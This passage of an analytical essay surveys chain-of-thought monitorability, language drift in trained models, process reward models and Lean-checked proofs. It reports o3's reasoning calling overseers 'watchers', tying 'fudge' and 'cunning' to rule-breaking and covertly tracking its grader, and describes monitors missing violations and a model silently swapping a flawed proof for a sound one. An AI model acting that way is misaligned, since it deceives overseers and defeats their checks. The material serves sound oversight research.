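Asking a model to explain itself is a poor substitute for reading its text. When Hao and colleagues asked models why the item was missing, the models acknowledged a plainly objectionable inserted reason, such as hatred of humans, in only 1% to 18% of replies, depending on the model. They acknowledged milder reasons in 14% to 71% of replies.

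Models also seem to keep using a word's usual meaning after they are given a new one. De Leeuw, Nahon and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Deception*, gave four models a table of new symbols for the digits and for the plus and equals signs, then asked them to solve additions written in those symbols. In the hardest version, the symbols were ordinary words that together formed a question. With "what" for 3, "is" for 4, "France" for the plus sign and so on, the sum 34825 + 6071 became "what is the capital of France, answer in one word". The correct answer is 40896, but a model that uses the words' usual meanings will answer "Paris".

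| Model | Correct: nonsense symbols | Correct: unrelated words | Correct: words forming a question | Answered the question instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94% | 90% | 40% | 0% |
| o1 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 6% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 100% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96% | 90% | 40% | 10% |

The models seldom answered the question. More often, they attempted the sum and got it wrong, although the additions were the same in every version. GPT-4o attempted the sum every time but got only 40% right in the hardest version. Each figure comes from just 50 responses.

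De Leeuw and colleagues acknowledge that a phrase like "answer in one word" may itself have had an effect, perhaps by making the model less likely to work through the sum. If so, the phrase would still have affected the model through its ordinary meaning. They also conclude that language models do not really reason, which is hard to reconcile with o1's score of 94%. These models are also old, and current ones would probably do better.

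An explicit definition in the prompt did not fully displace the usual meanings in GPT-4o and R1, which matters for the comparison with the car. A complete swap of meanings, like the misread digits in the arithmetic example, therefore seems unlikely for common words. But thousands of rounds of training influence a model much more strongly than a definition in a prompt.

### How far developers can rely on the text

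Expectations for chain-of-thought monitoring have fallen since Korbak and colleagues recommended it to developers in 2025. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* still presented models' limited control over this text as reassuring. By September, OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and stressed the need for auditing methods that look beyond the chain of thought. OpenAI expects reasoning to keep getting harder to monitor as models grow more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties on which monitoring depends are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

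A monitor can miss more violations when it has more text to read. Exame describes a simulation in which GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of rule violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of them when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of records or an explanation. In other studies, the chain of thought helped monitors find problems that the actions did not reveal.

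Training may be able to make models easier to monitor again. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes a reward for chains of thought that are informative about the model's own answer. The reward uses mutual information, which measures how much knowing the text reduces uncertainty about the answer. The method needs no correct answers and no monitor. It improved monitoring in all three models that earlier training had made harder to monitor.

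This reward strengthens the link between text and answer, but in theory it doesn't determine what the words mean. If a model swapped two words everywhere in its chains of thought, the mutual information between the text and the answer would stay the same. The monitors in these tests did get better at predicting what the models would do, so the models presumably kept to ordinary English. Pretraining would explain this, since the reward doesn't require ordinary English.

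### Which part of the comparison survives

In language models too, a reward that ignores the chain of thought gives an overseer no assurance that it is free of invalid steps, unfaithful reasoning or misgrounded concepts. In the random-wall mazes, accuracy rose sharply while the reasoning got worse.

The evidence for misgrounded concepts is much weaker. None of these experiments found a model with the car's fault, which is to apply a word to the wrong thing and then rely on that word for the answer. The swapped maze models wrote about the wrong maze, but their training gave them no reason to use what they wrote. In the experiment with the lists, the answers depended on the words, but the researchers had supplied those words.

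A researcher could look for such a model directly, for example by testing the language model that grades proofs and writes "this argument is rigorous" before its verdict. The researcher could change the sentence to "this argument is not rigorous" and see whether the verdict changes, then give the model sound proofs with an untidy layout and see whether it still calls them rigorous. If the verdict changes and the model doesn't call the untidy proofs rigorous, it has the same fault as the car, because it bases its verdict on "rigorous" but uses the word to mean tidy. A model that passed would need retesting after further training, since rewards might gradually change the meanings it learned in pretraining.

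## Intermediate language that changes meaning during training

Training can change the meaning of a word that a model already used correctly. The clearest measurement of this comes from a translation experiment in *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019). One small model translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the training rewarded only the German. Researchers call the resulting change in the English "language drift". Human translations of the same sentences existed, so Lee and colleagues could measure how far the English had moved from a correct translation.

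### From French to German through English

Both models had first learned to translate from transcripts of TED talks, so the relay began with real English. Lee and colleagues then trained the pair on picture captions that exist in French, English and German. For each French caption, the first model writes an English sentence e, and its reward is

R = log p(German caption | e)

where p is the probability that the second model gives to the correct German caption after reading e. Meanwhile, the second model learns to produce the correct German from whatever the first one writes. Neither model sees the correct English during this stage.

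Lee and colleagues scored both languages with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many words and short phrases a translation shares with a human one. The German score rose from 16.3 to 24.5, while the English score fell from 27.2 to 12.4. When they trained only the second model, which kept the English fixed, the German score still reached 22.4, so most of the improvement didn't require any drift.

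One caption describes an old man in a black jacket looking at a table. The first model's English was "a old teaching black watching on the table", followed by "table" five more times. From this, the second model produced German that means "an older man in a black shirt is looking at the table". The German is nearly right, even though the English has no word for "man".

Anyone reading that English would notice that something was wrong, but a change in the meaning of a single word is harder to notice. One trained pair of models used "punk" to mean "child". Their English for a child sitting on a rock was "a punk sitting sitting on on a broken", and the German correctly described the child and the rock. Of 35 test captions whose human translation contained "child", the model used "punk" in 15. Nothing in the training data connected the two words, so the models must have arrived at this use while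 training together.

"Punk" has the same fault as the car's "red light". The first model applies the word to the wrong thing, and the German depends on that word because the second model receives only the English. The maze and list experiments did not find this combination of misuse and dependence. The fault is a joint reasoning shortcut because the second model learned to treat "punk" as "child" instead of following a fixed dictionary.

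Learning English beforehand did not prevent the change. But the models were tiny and had learned from a modest collection of talks, while a modern language model's training data includes "punk" and "child" in vastly more contexts.

### What fluency fixes and what pictures fix

Lee and colleagues tried adding two terms to the reward. The language-model term, β log p_LM(e), penalises text that doesn't look like English. Here p_LM(e) is the probability that a separate model of English gives to the sentence e, and β sets the term's weight. The image term used a model trained to match human captions to pictures. It gave the first translator a higher reward when its English sentence fitted the picture that the caption described.

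The table gives the BLEU scores. The language-model term depends on the separate model's training data, so the table shows one version trained on Wikipedia and one trained on picture captions.

| Added to the reward for German | English in between | Final German |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12.4 | 24.5 |
| Images | 14.2 | 26.2 |
| Language model (Wikipedia) | 21.6 | 26.9 |
| Language model (Wikipedia) and images | 23.7 | 27.9 |
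| Language model (captions) | 25.1 | 27.7 |
| Language model (captions) and images | 26.2 | 27.9 |

The language-model term made the biggest difference to the score, but much of the improvement was in grammar. In the example of the old man, it produced "a old man in a jacket looking on the table", which reads almost normally but leaves out the jacket's colour. Adding the image term restored the detail that the jacket was black.

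Word counts show the same pattern. Lee and colleagues checked how often the model used a word that appeared in the human translation. The language-model term raised this rate from 57% to 72% for determiners such as "the" but only from 38% to 39% for nouns, and lowered it from 32% to 21% for adjectives. Adding images raised the rate to 43% for nouns and 33% for adjectives. The language-model term also reduced, but did not eliminate, swaps of words like "punk" and "child". Lee and colleagues saw none after adding images.

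Requiring fluency mainly constrains the form of a message. Lee and colleagues illustrate this with a model that has to communicate "2 elephants and 1 lion". If the model only has to write good English, it could send "democracy is a political system", as long as the other model can decode it. *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (2020) gives a real example from a captioning game. Without a penalty for moving away from the original captioning model, the trained model wrote "it is camping camping". With the penalty, it wrote "mike is sitting on the tent", which is grammatical, but "on" is wrong.

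Form and meaning aren't fully separate, though. A language model trained on captions did better without images than the one trained on Wikipedia did with them. This may be because the caption model had learned what captions usually mention, and would assign a higher probability to a child on a rock than to a punk on a rock. It would protect much less against swapping "boy" and "girl", since both are common in captions. Images should protect more because, like concept labels, they tie a word to something the two translators cannot change.

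*Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning* (Lu, Singhal and colleagues, 2020) presents a later remedy, which repeatedly copies the model, trains the copy on the task for a while, and then trains the original to imitate the copy's output. This reduced drift in a translation game and improved performance on the task. The reduction in drift presumably depends largely on the original model's pretraining, since the method adds no other source of meaning, such as pictures or a separate language model.

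### Odd words in reasoning models

A large reasoning model writes its chain of thought and then reads it, so it could develop a private vocabulary even without a second translator to agree a code with. The best-known candidate is o3, an OpenAI reasoning model that is now several generations old. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, published a study of o3's reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment*, the study found that o3's reasoning used words such as "illusions", "marinade", "overshadow" and "vantage" far more often than ordinary web text does.

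Some of the unusual words had fairly stable meanings. "Watchers" often meant human overseers, while "fudge" and "cunning" tended to appear in connection with rule-breaking. Others, including "illusions" and "overshadow", changed meaning from one passage to the next. In The Cognitive Revolution interview *RL's a Hell of a Drug*, Bronson Schoen of Apollo said the vocabulary grew sharply during training but never settled into a consistent set of meanings, which would make it harder to record in a glossary than "punk".

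The most extreme text may come from safety training rather than from the reward for correct answers. o3 sometimes wrote strings such as "disclaim disclaim overshadow overshadow". In the discussion of *The unintelligibility is ours*, a participant who worked on the o3 study attributes this repetition almost entirely to safety training, which came after capability training. On this account, capability training changed what words meant in a less obvious way.

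Others in that discussion doubt that drift is the normal result of such training. They point out that o3's reasoning is far stranger than that of many other models, including more capable ones. The reply is that other developers may have trained their models' reasoning to look tidy, which outsiders usually can't check. Newer OpenAI models also produce some odd text. One participant quotes the documentation for GPT-5.3-Codex, which says that 0.55% of the model's reasoning tokens were in non-Latin scripts, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5.

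Evidence from openly available models is weaker than it first seemed. For *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose tested 14 models on difficult science questions. Every reasoning model except the Claude models sometimes wrote text hard or impossible to follow, then returned to clear English for its answer. When Jose cut off one model's reasoning where it became illegible and demanded an answer, accuracy fell by 53%. He took this to mean the illegible text was useful, but critics replied that the cut also removed any sensible reasoning that came later.

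*R1 CoT illegibility revisited* then repeated the test of DeepSeek R1 using a different company to run the model. By its count, about 20% of R1's original chains of thought had received one of the worst legibility scores. None did in the repeat, and the model also answered more questions correctly. Jose accepted that a faulty set-up at the first company had probably affected his results, and that his paper lacked good evidence for some of its claims. Gibberish in a chain of thought can therefore result from a fault in how the model is run.

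### Whether readable reasoning costs performance

Developers would have grounds to tolerate strange language if it helped models reason. DeepSeek faced a similar choice with R1-Zero, an early model whose reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, DeepSeek started from thousands of examples of conversational reasoning and added a reward for staying in one language (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025). Sullivan and Koller note in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) that the language reward reduced performance, and they offer a proof that some such loss is unavoidable.

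They define the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E_x [ D_KL( P(· | x) ‖ π(· | x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt, P is the distribution of what people would write in response, and D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Both distributions cover the chain of thought and the answer together.

Sullivan and Koller prove that a reward for correct answers does not limit drift. A model could move almost all its probability to the chain of thought that people would be least likely to write, follow it with the right answer, and lose no reward. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate fixed examples, does limit drift. The proof shows only that drift is possible, and Sullivan and Koller say that the reward does not by itself cause it.

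Sullivan and Koller also prove that, for any limit on drift, some model beyond the limit earns a higher reward. They infer that developers may have to give up readable reasoning to get the best performance, but this conclusion is too strong because of how they define drift. Their measure, a divergence, becomes infinite when a model gives zero probability to something a person might write. People sometimes give wrong answers and a perfect model never does, so a perfect model has infinite drift even if all its reasoning is in plain English. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift in their theorem can come entirely from the answers, though they still count it as a change in language.

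Other experiments suggest that, in practice, keeping the intermediate language readable can reduce performance only slightly or not at all. In the translation relay, both additions to the reward kept the English closer to normal and improved the German. Jose drew 100 responses to each question from one model and found almost no correlation between how legible the reasoning was and whether the answer was right.

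### Ordinary words in a new sense

A reader will notice that "marinade" is odd in the middle of a coding problem, but may not notice when an ordinary word in a plausible sentence has changed its meaning. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (March 2026) reports such changes in o3. It examined versions of the model from successive points in capability training and recorded what the words "reward", "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" referred to.

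The model rarely used these words early in training. Later it used them more often, and more of the uses referred to something outside the scenario it was working on, such as whoever or whatever might be grading it. In a test built around a game, for example, a reader might take "scoreboard" to mean the score in the game when the model meant the grading of the test. Researchers could find words like "illusions" by comparing the model's word frequencies with those on the web, but they had to read a large amount of reasoning by hand to find the new uses of words like "scoreboard".

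This is evidence that ordinary words can come to refer to unexpected things in a large model, but the change is milder than the one from "child" to "punk". "Watchers" still means people or systems that watch, and a reader who knows about the test can work out which ones. The counts include only uses that the researchers could interpret, and they don't show whether the model's answers depended on the words.

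Sullivan and Koller show some closer matches from much smaller models, which they trained by rewarding correct answers to school arithmetic problems. In one problem, John adopts a dog and takes it to a groomer who charges $100, with a 30% discount for new customers. A Llama model with about a billion parameters wrote that "the total cost of the dog is $100", subtracted the discount to get $70, and gave $70 as the cost of the grooming. The arithmetic and the answer are right, but "the total cost of the dog" means the cost of the grooming.

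In another problem, Lily made 50 friends and Amy made 20 more than Lily, and the task is to find their total. A Gemma model of similar size wrote that "Lily's total friends" were 50 + 50 = 100, then added 20 to reach the correct total of 120. The label is wrong, but 100 is a correct intermediate value.

Sullivan and Koller also checked that their models used the reasoning they wrote. Replacing a chain of thought with one from a different problem made the original answer less likely in every model. But these examples are single solutions chosen as illustrations. Lee and colleagues could count how often "punk" meant "child", but there is no such count for "the cost of the dog", which may just have been a slip.

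Legibility tests would probably miss this fault even if it were common. To measure drift, Sullivan and Koller cut each chain of thought at ten points and asked other small models, which had not seen the problem, to guess the final answer from the part before the cut. For Llama and Gemma, which could solve very few of the problems before training, the guesses were worse when the reasoning came from models trained with rewards than when it came from models trained to imitate written solutions. There was almost no difference for a Qwen model that could already solve most of the problems. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift appears when a model has to learn something new, but three small models and one set of problems are weak evidence for that.

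Their readers could easily have followed the solution about the dog, which leads clearly to $70. A reader who has not seen the problem cannot know that it gives no price for the dog. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a related test, in which a weaker model continues a stronger model's partial reasoning. This test also measures whether the text is usable, and a weaker model could continue from "the cost of the dog" to the right answer without noticing the mistake.

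None of these studies has found a large reasoning model that uses an ordinary word the way the translators used "punk". Lee and colleagues could recognise the swap because they had the correct English for every sentence, but o3's reasoning has no correct version to compare it with.

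## Grading every step of the reasoning

A grader who could see the dog problem would have marked "the total cost of the dog is $100" as wrong. In process supervision, a grader checks every step a model writes. This is a promising way to catch misgrounded concepts during training, but only where the grader can see what the step describes.

### How a step grader works

People cannot read everything a model writes in training, so developers train a second model, called a process reward model, to grade it. Given a problem and a partial solution, it estimates the probability that the latest step is correct. Developers can use these estimates to pick the best of several solutions, or to reward a model during training for steps that score well.

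The grader itself has to learn from graded examples. Uesato and colleagues collected 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions from human annotators. Even with grade-school problems, they threw out about a fifth of the data because some annotators agreed too rarely with the others or some problems were ambiguous.

Human grading is slow, so many developers produce the labels automatically. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *VisualPRM*, did this for questions about images. To label a step, they had a model finish the solution from that point 16 times, and computed

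mc = (continuations that reach the correct answer) / (all continuations)

A step counted as correct if mc was above zero, so one success in 16 was enough. Under this rule, about 10% of the roughly 2 million labeled steps counted as incorrect.

A label like this is another check on the final answer. The continuation may correct an earlier mistake or reach the right answer by luck. On a question with four options, a model that guessed at random would be right at least once in 16 attempts about 99% of the time, so almost any step would pass. Wang and colleagues tried a stricter threshold to reduce false passes, but it made their grader worse.

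Other developers get their labels from a language model's judgement. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) has a model judge whether a step is sound, even when the reasoning after it reaches the right answer. *VRPRM* (2025) takes step scores from a larger model, which sees the images, question, reference answer and whole solution. These labels can be better than the automatic ones, but their quality depends on how well the model judges each step.

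### Outcome and process supervision on school arithmetic

Uesato and colleagues ran the first careful comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a task in ordinary language. They used GSM8K, a set of school word problems with whole-number answers, and a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters.

One version of the model learned from final answers. It started with five worked examples in its prompt, wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and trained on the ones that ended in the correct answer. Another version learned to imitate solutions written by people. This counts as process supervision in the comparison because the training covers every step, although nobody grades the model's own work.

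They also trained two kinds of reward model, both of which gave a score after each step. The process reward model learned from the human step labels, while the outcome reward model learned only from whether the finished solution had the correct answer.

For each test problem, every version again wrote 96 solutions, and either a majority vote or a reward model selected one. For each version, people then graded the steps of 200 solutions with correct answers. The table's last column gives the share of those solutions with at least one faulty step.

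| Training | Selection | Wrong answers | Right answers with a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitation | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Outcome reward model's scores | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Imitation | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
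| Imitation, then process reward model's scores | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

With majority voting, the two versions gave almost the same number of wrong answers, so an overseer who checked only answers would have thought them about equally good. But the version that learned from final answers had faulty reasoning behind nearly a fifth of its correct answers. The size of the gap is uncertain because the graders often disagreed. The rates were 7.9% for that version and 4.8% for the other if both graders had to agree that a step was wrong, and 31.7% and 18.0% if one was enough.

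The outcome reward model was trained without step labels, yet its scores matched human step labels more often (85%) than they matched its own training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suspect that the model learned to recognise correct steps instead of working out the answer, because recognising them is easier.

They warn that this may be special to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to the right answer. In the driving example, by contrast, the car's false step "there is a red light" leads to the correct action every time a pedestrian steps out, so an outcome reward model would not penalize it.

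One of the faulty solutions is much like the one about the dog. The problem asks how many face masks Tyrion uses every two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. The model correctly found that he uses 6 a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by 2, and gave the correct answer of 12. Uesato and colleagues chose this solution because it was bad, so it isn't typical.

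### Faulty steps in newer models

Newer models also reach right answers through wrong steps. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) examined 1,000 solutions from Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with its long reasoning mode switched off. In solutions with correct answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong, and in those with incorrect answers, 49.9% were right. Rewarding only the final answer would therefore have reinforced wrong steps and discouraged many right ones.

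*Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses a different measure and reports a lower figure. Of 996 correct answers from several models, 66 (6.6%) received a low reasoning score. The score depends on how many steps of a standard solution appear in the model's text, so a valid but unusual method could score badly and a solution with one false step could score well. Neither figure is directly comparable with the 2022 rates, which count solutions with any faulty step.

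These rates also depend on how reliably someone can recognise a faulty step. *EngTrace* (2025) tested this on engineering problems by having an expert read the steps that a language-model judge had flagged in solutions with correct answers. Only 7 of the 15 flagged steps contained real errors. Together, the judge and a separate program that checked the arithmetic found only 36% of the flawed steps in those solutions. The arithmetic program's flags were much more reliable. Of the 189 that the expert read across all the solutions, 171 pointed to real errors.

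Fifteen flags are too few to give a precise error rate, but the result is a reason to distrust any count of faulty steps based only on a language model's judgement. Such a count may include sound steps and miss many faulty ones. It also combines all kinds of mistakes, so it cannot show how many of the steps involved a misgrounded concept.

### One chain and two graders

A grade on a reasoning step can serve as a label for a concept only if the grade depends on whether the concept applies. Suppose a self-driving car writes out its reasoning when a pedestrian steps into the road. A text grader gets only what the car writes, while an image grader also gets the dashcam picture.

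| Step | Text grader | Image grader |
|---|---|---|
| There is a red light | Pass | Fail |
| Red lights mean stop | Pass | Pass |
| Stop | Pass | Pass |

The text grader has no grounds for rejecting the opening line, because the line is a statement of fact that agrees with everything else on the page. The image grader fails the line because the picture contains no red light. Training on that grade gives the network the same information a human concept label would have given it, that "red light" does not apply to this picture.

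Reading more carefully would not help the text grader, because its marks don't depend on the picture. If x is the picture, c the concept values that the car writes down and y its action, the text grader's marks are a function g(c, y). A car that reports every pedestrian as a red light will write the same three lines for a pedestrian as for a real red light, and get the same three passes. The marks therefore rule out no remappings beyond those that the driving rule and the correct actions already rule out. The image grader's marks are a function g(x, c, y), so they can change when the same words accompany a different picture.

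Even the image grader would miss some mistakes. If a pedestrian crosses in front of a red light, "there is a red light" is true and passes, although the car may be reacting to the pedestrian. Only pictures that contain one without the other can show which of them the car means by "red light". A grader that marks only what the car writes may also miss what the car leaves out. If the grader is a model that learned about traffic from the same correct actions, it may call a pedestrian a red light too. A human grader may also be wrong about what a picture shows.

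Many graders for mathematics work from text. *FAPO* (2025) gives its graders the problem, the correct answer and the model's solution. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) has a judge look for guesses, skipped steps, logical or arithmetic errors, and misused definitions, theorems or formulas.

For school mathematics this is enough, because the steps refer only to things in the problem. When a solution says that Tyrion goes out three times a day, the grader can look at the sentence that says so. A grader who reads the problem is in the same position as one who can see the dashcam picture. School mathematics makes process supervision look better than it is, because the grader has all the relevant facts and wrong steps rarely produce right answers.

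An AI agent working on a company's computers might write "nobody uses this account any more" and then delete the account. A grader who reads only the agent's text can't check whether that statement is true. To check it, the grader needs access to the account's records and has to know what counts as use.

### Steps that describe pictures

Questions about images are a better test of process supervision, because a step can be clear, relevant and consistent with the rest of the solution but describe something that isn't in the picture. Wang and colleagues' test, VisualProcessBench, contains 2,866 solutions to mostly mathematical questions about diagrams, charts and other images. The solutions came from leading models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

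Thirteen people with at least a university degree spent three days grading 26,950 steps. They saw the image, the question and the correct answer. They marked 16,585 steps as correct and 7,691 as incorrect, and the rest contained no real reasoning. The grading cost roughly $1,440, at about $37 per person per day. Human labels for steps about ordinary pictures can therefore be cheap, but they would cost far more where only a specialist could tell whether a step was true.

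We can't tell from the labels how often a right answer rested on a misread image, because they record whether a step is wrong but not why. A misread angle and a failed multiplication get the same label. To find out, someone would have to find the incorrect steps in solutions with correct answers and sort them by cause. The closest evidence is still Stein and colleagues' study of much smaller systems, in which Scallop answered some questions about scenes correctly from the wrong symbols.

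The test does show how well models notice faulty steps. A grader's result is the average of two F1 scores, one for correct steps and one for incorrect steps. An F1 score is high only if the grader finds most steps of that kind and is usually right when it labels a step that way. The maximum is 100, and random guessing gets 50.

| Grader | Score |
|---|---|
| InternVL2.5-8B | 48.0 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 52.6 |
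| GPT-4o | 60.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 60.5 |
| Process reward model from Wang and colleagues | 62.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 62.3 |

All of these graders had the image, and some still did no better than chance. InternVL2.5-8B scored 76.8 on correct steps but 19.2 on incorrect ones, because it passed nearly every step. A grader that passed every step without using the image would score about 81 on correct steps and 0 on incorrect ones. An overseer therefore cannot assume that a grader given the image checks the steps against it.

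Later process reward models have improved on this only slightly, if at all. *Athena* (2025) reports a score 3.9 points above Wang and colleagues' with a grader of similar size. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (October 2026) reports 62.23 for its best grader, although it calculates the overall score differently. The general models in the table are old, and current ones would probably do much better.

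A grader may not need to master a subject to find mistakes in it. *Training Vision-Language Process Reward Models for Test-Time Scaling in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) describes a grader with 3 billion parameters whose only mathematical training was in elementary operations. It did about as well as GPT-4o on VisualProcessBench, which includes much harder mathematics.

How researchers score a grader affects whether they notice this bias towards passing. In ProcessBench, a similar test for written mathematics, the grader must identify the earliest error in a solution or report that there is none. Its score is the harmonic mean of its accuracy on flawed solutions and its accuracy on sound ones (*Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, 2026). A grader that never reported an error would score zero, even though it would be right about every sound solution.

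A weak grader can still improve a model's answers. Wang and colleagues had InternVL2.5-8B write eight solutions to each question and used their process reward model to pick one. Average accuracy across seven sets of questions rose from 32.8% to 41.2%. Majority voting scored 2.4 points lower. To raise accuracy, a grader only has to rank solutions with right answers above the others, which it can do while missing many misread images. Developers who judge a step grader by the accuracy it adds are therefore still checking only the answers.

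### Proofs that a computer checks

Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs, has a step checker that is, for practical purposes, perfect. It accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier steps. An author can leave a gap with the keyword "sorry", but Lean reports it. A complete proof that passes establishes its formal statement. But Lean grades only the text, so it does not check whether that statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

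Most mathematics is written in ordinary language, so somebody has to translate it into Lean before Lean can check it. AI models increasingly do this translation, which mathematicians call autoformalisation. A translation compiles if Lean accepts it, and it is faithful if it means the same as the original. The compile rate is easy to measure because Lean reports every success and failure, but measuring faithfulness takes a person who understands both versions. A high compile rate can therefore hide a much lower rate of faithful translation.

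In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra a true theorem with a wrong proof and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The theorem was that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof claimed that the expression equals (x − 1)(x + 1)², but at x = 0 the expression is 1 and the product is −1. Astra returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and compiled.

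Astra had replaced the original argument with a better one, so a user who saw the successful check might wrongly conclude that the original was sound. Bastounis and colleagues picked their examples to show the problem, so the examples prove that a translation can compile without being faithful to the original, but not how often this happens. They also argue that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which no computer program can solve for every case. That argument concerns the worst possible texts, so it is weak evidence about how often translations of ordinary papers fail.

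The main case is a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to these equations can break down in finite time, and released a paper with a Lean version. One lemma in the paper bounds a function and its derivatives up to order m using derivatives of another function up to order m + 4. The corresponding Lean results need derivatives up to order m + 5, so they assume more and do not establish the lemma as the paper states it. Elsewhere, the two versions differ in both the bound and the argument for it.

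Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong, and they accept that the Lean code shows the theorem is correct. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, OpenAI says that its models may have produced two different proofs. The mismatch between the paper and the Lean code hardly matters to anyone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, but mathematicians who study the paper to learn why it is true are reading an argument that Lean has not checked.

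### A correct proof of the wrong problem

A faulty statement does more damage than a changed argument, because the checker then certifies the answer to a different question. This happened in late 2025 with problem 124 in the online collection of the mathematician Paul Erdős's problems. The problem is about writing whole numbers as sums of powers of several fixed bases. Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, found a proof and wrote it in Lean within hours, and reports soon called it the solution to a historic puzzle.

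Some mathematicians were more careful. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's forum, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the formal statement was right. He thought there was an issue with the version Google DeepMind had helped to formalise. Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle* quotes the Harmonic mathematician Boris Alexeev, who believed the statement Aristotle proved was faithful to the one on the problem's web page, and slightly stronger.

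The problem's history is consistent with Alexeev's belief. Erdős stated the problem in three papers but left out a key condition in two of them. Without that condition, the problem follows from Brown's criterion, a known result. Under this criterion, an increasing list of whole numbers starting with 1 can produce every positive whole number as a sum of distinct entries if each entry is at most one more than the total of those before it. The powers of two are an example, since 1, 2, 4 and 8 give every number up to 15. Nobody had noticed how easy the problem was without the missing condition until Aristotle proved that version.

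Here the checker worked correctly, and the AI proved the statement it was working on. The fault was in the human's statement, which described an easier problem than the one that had made it worth listing. The name "Erdős problem 124" was therefore already attached to the wrong problem when the AI received it, whereas in the driving example the designers' words meant what they intended and the network misapplied "red light". The comparison is loose, since nobody trained Aristotle to misuse a word, but an overseer who relied on the passing proof would have been misled in a similar way.

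There are probably other cases like this, because many statements in the Erdős collection are flawed when read literally. Epoch AI's *announcing frontiermath erdos* describes a test for AI systems made of 68 Erdős problems in Lean. Google's Formal Conjectures project had already formalised 50, and Epoch AI had an AI model formalise the other 18. Epoch AI says these 18 are fairly simple and have passed an initial review but may still contain errors.

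A practical safeguard is to keep theorem statements in a separate folder from the proofs, as in the template described in *Updates* (gasstationmanager, 2026). The template uses two programs, SafeVerify and Comparator, to confirm that each proof establishes exactly the listed statement, so an AI model can't make its task easier by changing the theorem. A person can read a short list of statements much more easily than thousands of lines of proof, but has to know the subject well enough to notice a missing condition. The template would have caught the error in problem 124 only if such a person had read the statement.

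### What Lean checked in OpenAI's October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. For a smaller release in August, the model had formalised every argument, according to OpenAI's announcement, which thezvi quotes in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

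For the results without a Lean version, readers have only the written proof. OpenAI said that some of these could contain issues, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the company withdrew three manuscripts in less than 24 hours. Techno-Science attributes the withdrawals to a sign error in a proof, and says OpenAI revised fourteen other manuscripts to correct arguments, repair proofs or clarify conditions.

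For the other 42%, Lean confirms that the formal statement follows from the formal definitions. It does not confirm that the result is new or important, or that the manuscript's argument is the one it checked. It also cannot confirm that the formal statement is the one mathematicians wanted to settle. Among thousands of problems, a few may well have lost a condition before they reached the model, as problem 124 had, and finding those takes a mathematician who knows why somebody asked the question.

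## Searching a model for what it holds true by consistency alone

When an overseer cannot tell whether a statement is true, the model may still contain the answer. A model that accurately predicts the results of a plan must represent in some form what the plan does, even if no person could work it out. Some researchers try to get the answer from the model, either by training it to report what it represents or by searching its internal activity. The difficulty is recognising a true answer without already knowing the truth.

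### The vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the problem using an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's defences. Its main part, a predictor, takes in footage from a camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then looks for actions whose predicted footage people like. Some of its plans are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might let a thief swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, while the footage still looks perfect.

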